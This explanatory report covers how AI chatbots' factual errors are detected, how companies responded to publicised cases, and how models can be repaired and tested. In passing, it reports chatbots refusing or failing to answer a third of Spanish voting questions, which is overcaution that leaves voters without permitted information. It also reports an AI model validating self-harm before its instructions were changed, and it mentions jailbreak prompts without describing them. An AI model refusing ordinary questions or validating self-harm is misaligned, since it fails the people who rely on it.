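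Privacy limits what a company can sample, because a person or program has to read users' conversations about their illnesses, debts and evictions. OpenAI's forecasts, for instance, left out business accounts. A live error rate measured the same way would not cover a law firm's account, where a false deadline could be especially expensive. Fact-checking by web search adds another risk, because searching for a claim about a named person reveals that claim to the search engine. A small detector such as HaluGate can run on the operator's own machines, so the conversation is not sent to anyone else.

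### What users notice

User reports take little effort to collect and can reveal kinds of error that no tester thought of, but people report only the errors they notice. Even the people who checked claims for the GPT-5 system card, who were looking for errors, tended to catch fewer than the automated grader did. Chatbot users usually aren't looking for errors and probably notice far fewer.

Suppose 1,000 people receive a wrong answer, a fifth of them realise it, and one in twenty of those presses the report button. The company gets 10 reports, covering 1% of the cases. The reports also over-represent errors that are easy to spot, such as an absurd claim about eating rocks, and subjects the user already knows well. The tenant asked about the deadline because she didn't know it, so she may discover the error only when the court rejects her appeal weeks later. By then she may not think to tell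 the chatbot's maker.

A fall in the number of reports is weak evidence that a model has improved, because errors may have become more convincing rather than rarer. In OpenAI's tests on conversations that users had flagged, GPT-5.6 Sol was significantly less likely than GPT-5.5 to repeat the error a user had reported, but it made only slightly fewer errors overall. A company that checked only whether the reported errors were gone would have overestimated its progress.

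Companies can also collect signals that require no effort from users. The GPT-5 system card mentions how often people switch to another model and which responses they prefer. These signals measure satisfaction, so they can miss errors that users don't notice, as when a tenant is wrongly told she has thirty days and believes it.

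## How companies respond to publicly reported errors

Companies give an error far more attention once it is in the news. A tenant who reports a wrong deadline with a feedback button adds one complaint to a very large number of others. A newspaper, a broadcaster or a senator can often get a reply from the press office, and sometimes a change to the product. Five such episodes since 2023 and one large test of chatbots' answers about voting provide enough evidence to compare companies' responses.

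Publicly reported errors over-represent absurd answers and well-connected victims, because an error usually becomes news only if someone recognises it as false, can prove it and has an audience. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (Menczer, 2026) argues that when AI guidance harms someone's health, there is no record of it outside the platform and no channel for reporting it. Companies probably also respond faster to powerful people, such as senators, so the response times below are likely to be shorter than usual.

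Publicly reported errors also make testing look less effective than it is, because an error that a company finds and fixes before release causes no scandal. These reports therefore don't measure how often tests succeed, though they can still show whether a company missed something that a known kind of test would plausibly have caught.

### Satire and forum jokes in AI Overviews

In May 2024, about a week after Google announced AI Overviews for everyone in the US, people began sharing screenshots of the feature's stranger answers. One concerned how many rocks to eat, and another suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Google traced the rocks answer to a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website, and linked advice like the glue suggestion to jokes on discussion forums. Google also said many of the screenshots were fake, including some that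 showed dangerous advice about smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars. Companies that respond to public reports therefore have to spend time checking which ones are real.

After about a week of this, Google published its explanation and said it had already made more than a dozen technical changes. Some reduced the system's use of satire and of user-written content where it could mislead. Others limited when summaries appeared, through better detection of nonsensical questions and added restrictions for health searches and for queries where summaries hadn't proved helpful.

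The glue advice continued to appear after the announcement. *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) still described it as a persistent recommendation on 12 June. Publicity may make such an error harder to remove, because every article mocking the advice adds another web page that mentions glue and pizza together.

Google also reported in its post that fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with a summary had produced a violation of its content policies. That figure counts only harmful or obscene summaries, so it leaves out false summaries that were neither. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) describes a much later analysis, which found that one claim in nine lacked support in the source cited for it. Some of those claims may be true, but Google had said in 2024 that it built the feature to show only information backed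 up by top web results.

Testers were unlikely to ask how many rocks to eat, but this kind of error had been known since *WebGPT* in 2021. A tester could have turned a few hundred headlines from satirical websites into questions and counted how often the summary repeated the joke. Google says it tried to provoke failures before launch and tested typical queries and a share of live searches, but it doesn't say whether any of this covered satire. Typical queries would have helped little, because people rarely ask questions that only satirists have answered.

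### Health summaries and the limits of blocking a phrase

The next case involved serious health questions. On 3 January 2026, The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) reported that an AI Overview had wrongly told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, advice that experts called "really dangerous". Other summaries gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without accounting for the patient's age, sex or ethnicity, so someone with serious liver disease could wrongly conclude that they were healthy.

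By 11 January, about eight days after The Guardian published its findings, Google had removed the summaries for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests". *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* (Gregory, 2026) reported the removal, and two days later Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that neither search produced a summary. Google's actual response time was longer, because The Guardian had shown it the findings before publishing them.

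Google removed AI summaries only for the flagged phrases and not for health searches in general, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that slightly reworded versions of the same questions could still bring up a summary. A Google spokesperson declined to discuss individual removals but said the company acts when summaries lack context or break its policies.

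This seems inconsistent with Google's 2024 statement that it doesn't fix searches one by one. Google may have been working on a broader change at the same time, but its visible response did not help patients who worded the question differently.

Gregory's follow-up article, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, reported that Google gave too little prominence to its warnings that the medical advice might be wrong. A more prominent warning could have protected people however they worded their searches. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) reports a later ruling against the company, in June.

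This is one of the cases that a test seems most likely to have caught. The question about liver tests is an ordinary one in a subject that Google had singled out for extra protection in 2024. Doctors reviewing the summaries for a few hundred common medical searches would very probably have noticed that the "normal" range depends on the patient. A cheaper automated test might have missed this, because a grader that only compares each claim with the cited page will pass a correctly copied range even if the summary leaves out whom it applies to. There is no public account of whether Google had doctors review these searches.

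### Apple's false headlines

Apple's notification summaries used AI to condense the alerts on an iPhone's lock screen. In December 2024, a summary under the BBC's logo falsely said that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. Straight Arrow News' *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines* lists other false summaries of BBC alerts, including one that named the winner of a darts championship before the event began.

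The BBC complained to Apple that month. According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, Apple didn't respond until January, when it promised an update to make the role of AI clearer. Critics said this was not enough, because labelling a false headline would not correct it. Later in January, Apple switched off the summaries for all news and entertainment apps.

The feature kept producing false headlines between the complaint and the suspension. In the week of the suspension, it summarized alerts from The Washington Post as "Pete Hegseth fired". Apple first applied the suspension in a test version of its software and planned to extend it to everyone else later.

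Apple made smaller changes in the same test version. The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface* describes a label saying that the feature was still in testing, a warning about mistakes, italics for the summaries, and a way to turn them off from the lock screen. Apps outside news and entertainment kept their summaries, with these additions. Errors may be hardest to discover in those apps, because only the recipient sees the garbled summary of a private message, such as one from a doctor, whereas many journalists could see that a BBC headline was wrong.

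A test should have caught this failure, because a grader could judge each summary using only the original alert. Apple could have collected old news alerts, summarised them and compared each summary with its original, first by machine and then by hand where the two seemed to disagree. By the rule of three, testing 3,000 summaries would have had about a 95% chance of revealing any error that occurred once in a thousand. The Washington Post example combined several headlines in one line, so the test would have needed groups of alerts as well as single ones. It isn't publicly known whether Apple ran such a test or, if it did, whether it judged the error rate acceptable.

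### The names that ChatGPT would not write

In March 2023, ChatGPT produced lurid falsehoods about Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, who then threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation. They settled out of court (Willison, 2024). *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*, published by the technology blog Techdirt, reports that about a month after the threat, a reader of the blog noticed that ChatGPT broke down whenever Hood's name came up. OpenAI had therefore acted within about a month, without announcing the change.

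Hardly anyone else noticed until late 2024, when users found that the name "David Mayer" had the same effect. They soon found others, including the names of the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. A report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, attributes the behaviour to a hard-coded filter that stops the model's output before the user sees it. Several of the filtered names belonged to people who had complained that ChatGPT had defamed them. It wasn't clear which David Mayer the filter was meant for.

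The filter was both too broad and too narrow. 404 Media found that typing certain names anywhere in a message, even mid-conversation, produced an error and ended the chat. A student could not have asked about Zittrain's books, and anyone who pasted in a long document that mentioned Turley once would have lost the conversation. The filter also blocked mentions of other people named Brian Hood, a fairly common name. But it applied only to OpenAI's consumer apps. Willison reports that it did not affect the API that other companies use to access the same models, so a product built on the API could still repeat whatever the model generated about Hood.

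Public attention got one name, "David Mayer", unblocked. OpenAI said it was working on a fix, and the name worked again in less than a day, according to ZME Science. The other names stayed blocked, including Hood's, which by then had been filtered for about a year and a half.

If testers had asked the model about several hundred local politicians, they would have found that it makes false claims about people who rarely appear in its training text. They probably would not have found the false claims about this particular victim, because they could not have checked every living person. The sensible response to such a result would have been a general fix, such as training the model to decline questions about people it has little information about. A list of blocked names grows only when someone complains, so it protects only people who know what ChatGPT has written about them.

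### Gemma and a leading question

Gemma is a family of small Google models that developers can download and build on. Google also offered it in AI Studio, a website for trying out models. In autumn 2025, US senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented criminal allegations against her and supplied links to news articles that did not exist. At a Senate hearing, she had already questioned a Google representative about similar fabrications involving the activist Robby Starbuck, according to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025).

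Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio at the start of November. Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim* quotes a statement in which Google said that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, which it "never intended". AI Studio required users to attest that they were developers, but this evidently didn't keep others out.

Google did not change the model itself. Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) notes that developers could still reach Gemma through Google's programming interface. Anyone who had already downloaded a copy could also keep using it, and Google could not recall those copies. On 21 November, Blackburn complained in a second letter that Google had not meaningfully responded to the first.

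A false-premise test would plausibly have caught this error. Such a test asks the model whether real people have been accused of things they have never been accused of, and counts how often it says yes. Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint* (2025) quotes Ars Technica, which observed that someone had asked Gemma a leading question and that such errors are easy to find if one looks for them. This weakens the charge of malice against Google but strengthens the case for testing. It's quite possible that Google knew a small model would do badly on such questions and thought it didn't matter because it expected only developers to use it. In that case, Google misjudged who would use the product, and a better factuality test would not have helped unless Google had also tightened access.

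### Seven chatbots on how to vote

The five earlier episodes each began with one or a few striking answers. In the autumn of 2026, a US nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, searched for errors systematically. It had researchers ask seven products about 63 close midterm races: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they were close to what voters type.

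Gardner (2026) announced the interim results on 26 October in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. In a sample from that month, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. More importantly, 5.9% of all the answers, or about two in five of the faulty ones, could have misled a voter, for instance about a deadline, the day of the vote or a required step.

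Error rates varied widely around the average. About one in three of Claude's answers to voting questions was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. If each product answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%. A low rate is evidently achievable with current technology, so the higher rates are hard to defend as unavoidable.

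The products gave a refusal, an error message or no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A refusal doesn't misinform voters, but they still have to find the information elsewhere.

Test results can differ between a company's app and its developer interface, sometimes by a lot. In long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, described in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged 60% of the model's responses appropriate through the developer interface and 94% on Claude.ai, where the model receives Anthropic's standing instructions. In long conversations about elections, the scores were similar, at 90% through the developer interface and 88% on Claude.ai. Those conversations tested how the model handled attempted misuse, so they don't show whether the interface affects its accuracy about voting rules.

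When users ask about voter registration, polling places or election dates, Claude.ai also displays a banner, separate from the model's answer, that links to TurboVote, a nonpartisan source of voting information. The banner makes a wrong answer less dangerous, at least for voters who click the link.

### What Anthropic had tested

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests about elections before releasing it in September. Through the developer interface, the model gave a harmless response to 299 of the 300 harmful requests (99.67%) and refused none of the legitimate ones. On Claude.ai, it made no mistakes of either kind.

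These scores are compatible with Claude being wrong about voting in one answer out of three, because the tests measured something else. They checked whether the model would help someone deceive voters and whether it needlessly refused harmless requests. If a voter asked when registration closed and the model gave the wrong date, the answer would count as a success, since the model had not refused. The card's election section contains no measure of whether the model's statements about voting are true. (Gardner calls the tested product simply "Claude", so it may not have been Fable 5.1.)

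An earlier test, reported in Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026), came closer. It measured how often two previous models searched the web when asked about the midterms. Across more than 600 prompts, Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95%. Anthropic concluded that users were "consistently routed to up-to-date information", but a model can search and still find last year's rules, or find the right page and misread it. If Claude searched equally often in the October test, answers given without a search could account for an error rate of at most 8%, even if all of them were wrong. The remaining errors would have to come from answers given after a search.

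Anthropic had already run the right kind of test. An earlier Anthropic post describes how outside experts asked Claude questions, such as which forms of identification Ohio accepts from voters, and checked the answers. They found that an earlier version of Claude sometimes gave incorrect or outdated information. If Anthropic had repeated the test before the midterms, with a few hundred questions across the states, it would very likely have detected an error rate anywhere near one in three. Even with 100 questions, it could have estimated such a rate to within about nine percentage points.

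Public reports also show that this type of error was well known months before the vote. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported in May that nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. In August, States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) found that answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI were becoming more accurate but remained incomplete and inconsistent. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), published in September, tested six models and noted that the subject is hard because the rules differ from state to state, often from county to county, and can change between elections. The tests used different questions and standards, so their error rates can't be compared to show a trend.

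The nonprofit published its October results eight days before election day. By then the registration deadline had passed in many states, so no correction could help voters who had missed it.

### Speed and reach

A company facing a public error has roughly five emergency options. It can withdraw the product or feature, roll back to an earlier version, filter certain questions or answers, change the standing instructions it gives the model, or change the sources the model draws on. The table sorts the five episodes by the company's main response. The times run from the public report or complaint, except for Hood's, which runs from the threat to sue. In every case the error occurred before the starting point.

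| Case | Main response | Time taken | Where it applied | What remained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Overviews, 2024 | Changed sources, filters | About a week | Google's search summaries | Glue advice in June |
| Health summaries, 2026 | Filter | About eight days | Two exact searches | Reworded searches |
| Apple news alerts | Withdrawal | About a month | News and entertainment apps | Summaries in other apps |
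| Names in ChatGPT | Filter | Up to about a month | Consumer apps | Developer interface |
| Gemma | Withdrawal | Days | AI Studio | Developer interface, downloaded copies |

The type of response doesn't explain the differences in speed. Google and Apple both chose withdrawal, which is technically about the simplest response, but Google took days and Apple took about a month. Most of Apple's delay came from leaving the BBC's complaint unanswered and then trying a label before withdrawing. Apple also had less to lose than Google by acting early, since a reader without a summary still gets the original headline.

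None of the companies announced a rollback, which would have helped only if an update had introduced the error. Apple's summaries were a new feature, so there was no better version to restore. An older language model would probably have produced more false claims about a little-known mayor.

Changed instructions don't appear in the table either, but Anthropic's card describes an example from before a release. Reviewers noticed that Fable 5.1 tended to validate self-harm as a way of coping, so Anthropic added wording to the model's instructions on Claude.ai, which partly fixed the problem. Changing instructions is quick and works however users phrase their questions. But the new wording covers only Anthropic's app, and the company could only encourage developers to add similar safeguards to theirs. Instructions are also better for changing how a model responds than what it knows. A company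 can instruct a model to search before answering a question about voting, but it can't list every county's rules in the instructions.

Filters that catch more errors also tend to block more correct answers. Google blocked two exact phrases and missed rewordings of them. OpenAI blocked whole names, which also blocked every true statement about the people with those names. If a newspaper reported the tenant's case, the chatbot's maker could have it refusing all questions about eviction appeals within hours, but some people who would have received the right deadline would get no answer. That may well be acceptable for a few days while someone checks the law, but it is a poor solution for a year and a half.

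Companies tend to fix only the product in which the error was reported. Changing sources can improve answers to many questions at once, but only in the system that uses those sources. OpenAI's filter did not cover its developer interface, and Google left Gemma available through its own. A shop's customer-service bot that ran on either company's model would not have changed, and the shop might never have learned of the problem.

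## Repairing a known error so that it does not return

Filters and withdrawals keep people from seeing an error, but the model can still produce it when someone asks in a different way.

Suppose the tenant's complaint reaches the developer, and the model now correctly answers "How long do I have to appeal an eviction?" with ten days, the deadline in her state. Another tenant there may ask for the last day to contest an eviction, or ask in Spanish. A third may say that his notice came seventeen days ago and ask for help drafting an appeal. If the model drafts it without warning him that the deadline has passed, it has repeated the error without stating a number of days.

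A repair can also overcorrect. Thirty days is the right answer in some other states, so a model that learned never to say "thirty days" would mislead tenants there.

### Editing the stored fact

The most direct repair is to find and change the numbers inside the model that hold a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced ROME, the best-known method for this, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022).

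"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" (Meng et al., 2022) first investigated where a model stores a fact. Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", a GPT-2 model continues with "Seattle". The researchers added noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle" until it lost the answer, then restored the original internal values a few at a time. The values that brought "Seattle" back were mostly in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

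Each layer there contains a matrix of weights, *W*, that turns one list of numbers, the key *k*, into another, the value *Wk*. Roughly speaking, the key identifies the subject and the value carries what the model has stored about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes its key *k*\* and searches for a value *v*\* that makes the model answer "Paris". It then replaces *W* with:

*W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ / (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*)

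Here *C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying the new matrix by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*. For any other key *k*, the value shifts by the same amount, *v*\* − *Wk*\*, multiplied by:

*s* = (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) / (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*)

*s* is the share of the edit that reaches another question. A reworded question about the Space Needle has nearly the same key, so *s* is close to 1 and the model gives the new answer there too. For a question about Big Ben, *s* should be close to 0.

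The formula also suggests why a fact's implications are harder to update. A question about which landmarks to visit in Paris starts from a different key, so the edit barely affects it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) found that edited models often failed to update other facts that should have changed with the edited one, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found that edited models could recite a new fact but did very badly on questions that used it as a step, such as who is married to the British prime minister after an edit has changed the prime minister.

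The damage from repeated edits has been the larger obstacle for a company with thousands of complaints. Suppose each edit shifts an unrelated fact by 1% of a full edit, in a random direction. After 1,000 edits, the shifts add up to about √1,000 × 1%, or 32% of a full edit, and after 10,000 they add up to about 100%. If every shift were in the same direction, they would reach 100% after only 100 edits. MEMIT, a 2023 successor to ROME, spreads its changes over several layers and can insert 10,000 facts in one batch. But complaints arrive one after another, and *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) found that models edited repeatedly with either method first forgot things gradually and then broke down abruptly.

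Later work has improved the methods and made the early results look worse. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) restricts each change to directions that leave the values for a sample of existing knowledge unchanged, which greatly reduces the damage from long runs of edits. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests editing under realistic conditions and reports a success rate of 38.5%, compared with more than 95% in earlier studies. One reason for the difference is that earlier tests fed the model the correct words of the answer as it went along, so an early mistake could not affect the rest. When edits were made in sequence, the methods failed drastically after only 1,000.

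For a fact like the tenant's deadline, editing the weights therefore looks worse than giving the model the court's page.

### Unlearning a whole class of errors

A developer can train a model out of a habit instead of replacing one fact. Spracklen and colleagues did this with the habit of inventing software packages, the pieces of ready-made code that programmers install by name. A model asked for a plotting script may import the real package matplotlib along with "quickplot", which doesn't exist. An attacker can register the invented name and fill the package with malicious code, and the next programmer who follows the model's advice will install it.

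Adaptive unlearning is a loop. The model answers programming questions, and a program looks up every package it names in a copy of PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. The program then sorts the tokens in each answer into three groups and gives each its own training signal. Training makes the real names more likely and the invented names less likely, and it keeps everything else close to what the model would have written before. An earlier version left the third group out, and the model's coding got much worse.

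The penalty for an invented name works out as:

log(1 + *r*^*β*)

where *r* is the name's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, and *β* sets the strength. The penalty is about 0.69 at the start, when *r* is 1, and approaches zero as the name becomes rare, so the training stops pushing once it has done its job. Gradient ascent, an older approach that simply trains against the bad output, has no such brake and can damage neighbouring abilities.

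When a question stops producing invented package names, or after five rounds of training on it, the model rewords the question and the loop continues. Without rewording, 10.7% of the packages named in answers to the test questions were still invented. The rate was 3.9% with six rewordings and 6.3% with ten.

The table gives the main results for two open DeepSeek models. The coding score is the average over four standard tests.

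| Method | Invented names, 7B model | Coding score, 7B model | Invented names, 16B model | Coding score, 16B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21.2% | 67.0 | 27.8% | 77.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.2% | 67.0 | 13.8% | 77.4 |
| Adaptive unlearning | 2.6% | 68.6 | 6.1% | 73.2 |

That is a reduction of 88% for the smaller model, with no overall loss in coding performance, and of 78% for the larger one, whose overall coding score fell by about four points. On one of the four tests, the larger model's score fell from 81.1 to 73.2. Gradient ascent, the older method, halved the larger model's error rate without reducing its coding performance, so a company that cared mostly about code quality might reasonably prefer it.

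The results are strong evidence that a repair can survive rewording. They are weaker evidence about new tasks, because Spracklen and colleagues trained on 20 programming questions, chosen for producing many invented names, and tested on two variants of each. The benefit might be smaller for tasks outside those 20.

The repair also changed more of the model's behaviour than the paper's title suggests. Spracklen and colleagues measured how far the repair moved the smaller model's output probabilities from their original values. They emphasise the contrast between a shift of 0.08 for ordinary code and 1.42 for questions about packages, but the shift for general instructions was 0.99, about 15 times the shift that gradient ascent caused. They tested only coding ability, so the answers to general instructions may have become better, worse or merely different.

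The method needs an automatic way to tell true from false, and Spracklen and colleagues accept that this rules out open-ended factual claims. They suggest it could extend to bibliographic databases, where a cited paper either exists or doesn't. An attacker can still exploit an existence check by registering an invented package before training starts. The checker will then classify the name as real, and the model will learn to recommend it.

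The tenant's deadline fails a second requirement, that the suppressed text be wrong in every answer. "Quickplot" is always wrong, so training can safely suppress it everywhere, but "thirty days" is right for some tenants. A table of state laws could supply the correct answers, but training on it would have to teach the model the number for each state.

### Turning complaints into tests and training data

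The slower route leaves the current model unchanged and uses its reported errors to improve the next one. The developer stores the tenant's conversation up to the model's error, along with the correct answer, and reruns the case as a regression test on each new version.

The developer should rerun the test several times, because a model's answers vary between attempts. A new model that still gives the wrong deadline 30% of the time has a 70% chance of passing a single test but only a 3% chance of passing ten in a row. The developer should also store a few rewordings of the question and at least one translation, because the error is likely to return in those forms.

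Reported errors can also become training examples, as they did for GPT-4. But testing a model on a case it was trained on shows only that it has memorised the answer, so the developer has to keep some reported errors out of training to test on.

OpenAI took this precaution in its work on jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. It reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on GPT-6 Astra. It also assembled a fixed set of attacks, half of which came from an attacking model that had produced none of the training data. Astra refused more than 90% of the attacks in every category, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused between 6% and 59%. Refusing is a general behaviour, though, and may be easier to teach than thousands of separate facts.

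This route has become faster with more frequent releases. OpenAI published safety reports for new or updated models in April, July, August, September and October 2026, so it could have tested a summer release for an error reported in spring. But tenants with ten days to appeal cannot wait one to three months, so they need a stopgap such as a filter.

### Telling a patch from a general improvement

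OpenAI's nearest equivalent to a regression test for factual errors uses conversations that ChatGPT users flagged as containing a factual error. OpenAI removes identifying details and has the new model answer. It then measures how often the model repeats the error the user reported and how often the answer contains any factual error.

The gap between the two can show what kind of repair took place. In this invented example, an old model repeats the flagged error in 40% of conversations and makes some other error in 50%, independently of the first. Two new models each repeat the flagged error in 10% of conversations.

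| Model | Repeats the flagged error | Makes another error | Makes any error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old model | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| New model, reported errors patched | 10% | 50% | 55% |
| New model, better at facts generally | 10% | 12.5% | 21% |

A company that tracked only the first measure would think the two new models were equally good. But the patched model still makes other errors exactly as often as before, and users will find and report those next. Its rate of any error, the second measure, falls by about a fifth because the flagged error was the only one in some answers. A modest fall in the second measure therefore does not prove that the model has improved generally.

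The July results OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol looked like the middle row, with significantly fewer repeated errors but only slightly fewer overall.

Such a pattern could have two innocent explanations. The first is that the test consists of mistakes earlier models made, some of which were unlucky guesses. A new model that guessed just as often would usually guess something different, so it would repeat fewer of the old errors without being any more accurate. The second is that the new model may give longer answers. When OpenAI ran the test on GPT-5.5 in April, it found that the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because GPT-5.5 made more claims per answer and so had more chances to make an error.

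Astra's September results look closer to the bottom row. OpenAI reports that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to repeat the flagged errors and made substantially fewer errors overall, with the largest gains at the fastest, lowest-reasoning settings. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper models in the same family, also improved on both measures. But "substantially" is vague enough to describe either new model in the example.

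Testing a model on questions that nobody flagged is a better check of whether its improvement extends beyond reported cases. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Astra on AA-Omniscience, its closed-book test, and found a hallucination rate of 51% at the highest reasoning setting, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy rose only modestly, so most of the change came from Astra declining to answer far more often. This is good evidence that Astra improved on unreported cases too, at least in declining questions it can't answer.

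A developer can run the same check itself by scoring flagged and unflagged conversations side by side. OpenAI did so for the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, using flagged conversations, ordinary ChatGPT conversations with a lot of factual content, and difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. Compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, the error rate fell by roughly 60% on all three. If OpenAI had merely patched the reported errors, the flagged set should have improved much more than the others. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna improved by roughly 30% on both flagged and ordinary conversations. (The July result for Sol used a different version of the model and a different predecessor, so the two don't conflict.)

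The "hallucination" rates in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, are separate from these results. The announcement lists rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal benchmark. This appears to be the test it describes as measuring misleading claims about the model's own capabilities, such as saying it can use a tool that it lacks.

That figure also shows why a repair needs a fixed test. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that the rates changed to 2% and 9.4% a few hours after the first version of the post appeared, and were back at 4.2% and 12.2% by the next day. Astra's advantage went from about threefold to nearly fivefold and back while the models stayed the same. OpenAI told Forlini that results vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, the tools and the run. Two Stanford researchers, Anka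 Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the system card didn't give the number of test items for this benchmark. That number matters because a two-point change that means little on a test of 200 items would mean quite a lot on one of 20,000.

### From one complaint to a kind of error

A regression test built from the tenant's conversation is reactive, because it checks for an error that somebody has already reported. The developer can build on it proactively by working out what kind of mistake it was and looking for others like it. Perhaps the model gave her the rule from a more populous state. If so, tenants in dozens of other states could be getting wrong deadlines for appeals, rent arrears or the return of a deposit.

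Someone must then be able to tell right answers from wrong ones across the whole group. Spracklen and colleagues could do this for packages because a registry lists them all. For deadlines, a lawyer could compile a table of five time limits in each of the 50 states. Wording each question four ways, sometimes in Spanish, would give 1,000 tests, nearly all for errors that nobody has reported. By the rule of three, a model that passed them all would probably have an error rate below 0.3% on similar questions, as long as the tests resembled what tenants ask.

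The developer would again need to keep part of the set out of training and run the test early enough to act on the result. OpenAI's own tests showed that GPT-5.2 invented answers about missing charts, and the company released the model anyway. If the complaint went to a housing charity whose chatbot runs on the developer's model, the charity would have to pass it on, because only the developer can test the next version before every other customer gets it.

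Finally, somebody has to keep the table up to date. If a state cuts its limit from thirty days to ten and nobody updates the table, a model that gives tenants the correct deadline will fail the test, and one that still says thirty days will pass.

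## What each approach costs and who pays for the remaining errors

A company that pays a lawyer to keep its table of deadlines current spends its own money to prevent a loss that would otherwise fall on tenants. Companies face the same choice with other measures against factual errors. Whether a measure is worth buying depends on which errors it prevents or corrects and what it costs, but a company's decision to buy it also depends on who would bear the losses without it.

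### Which errors each measure reaches

In the table, "yes" means a measure can deal with most errors of a type when it works well. "Partly" means it misses many of them or works only under some conditions. The entries are judgments. Testing only finds errors, so the company still has to fix them.

| Type of error | Testing before release | Abstention | Grounding | Live detector | Fix after a report |
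| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented details | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Outdated facts | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| False premises in the question | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| False or satirical sources | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
| Claims about private people | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Failed tools | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |

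Abstention does little about outdated facts because a model's confidence is often as high for last year's rule as for this year's. False sources are even harder to handle because a single bad page can defeat several measures at once. Grounding brings the error into the answer, the model becomes less likely to abstain, and the detector finds no conflict between the answer and its source. A company that assumes its measures fail independently may therefore badly overestimate their combined effect. The company has to stop using the false source, but it may not know that until someone complains.

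When a tool fails, a detector can still mark the answer as unverified, which takes HaluGate about 12 milliseconds according to vLLM.

### Ten million answers a day

Suppose a service gives ten million factual answers a day and 5% contain a major error, so 9.5 million are right and 500,000 are wrong. The company adds three measures, starting with search, because a model should look for an answer before declining to give one. The percentages are invented, but those for search and the detector's catch rate are close to measured results.

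- Search turns half of the wrong answers into right ones, about the reduction OpenAI measured for GPT-5.2. Any right answers it spoils are already counted in that half.
- The model then declines half of the questions it would still get wrong and 5% of those it would get right.
- A live detector blocks half of the wrong answers that remain, close to HaluGate's catch rate, and 5% of the right ones.

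| Measures in place | Wrong answers if misses are unrelated | Wrong answers if a fifth of errors escape everything | Wrong answers if all measures miss the same errors | Right answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 9,500,000 |
| Search | 250,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 9,750,000 |
| Search and abstention | 125,000 | 156,250 | 250,000 | 9,262,500 |
| All three | 62,500 | 121,094 | 250,000 | 8,799,375 |

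If the three measures miss errors independently of one another, together they prevent seven out of eight errors. About 1.1 million questions a day go unanswered, and the service would have answered most of them correctly.

The next column assumes that no measure can remove 100,000 of the errors, perhaps because the web is wrong. Each measure removes 62.5% of the other errors, so each would still halve the total if the company tested it alone. Together, the measures leave nearly twice as many errors as they do in the first column.

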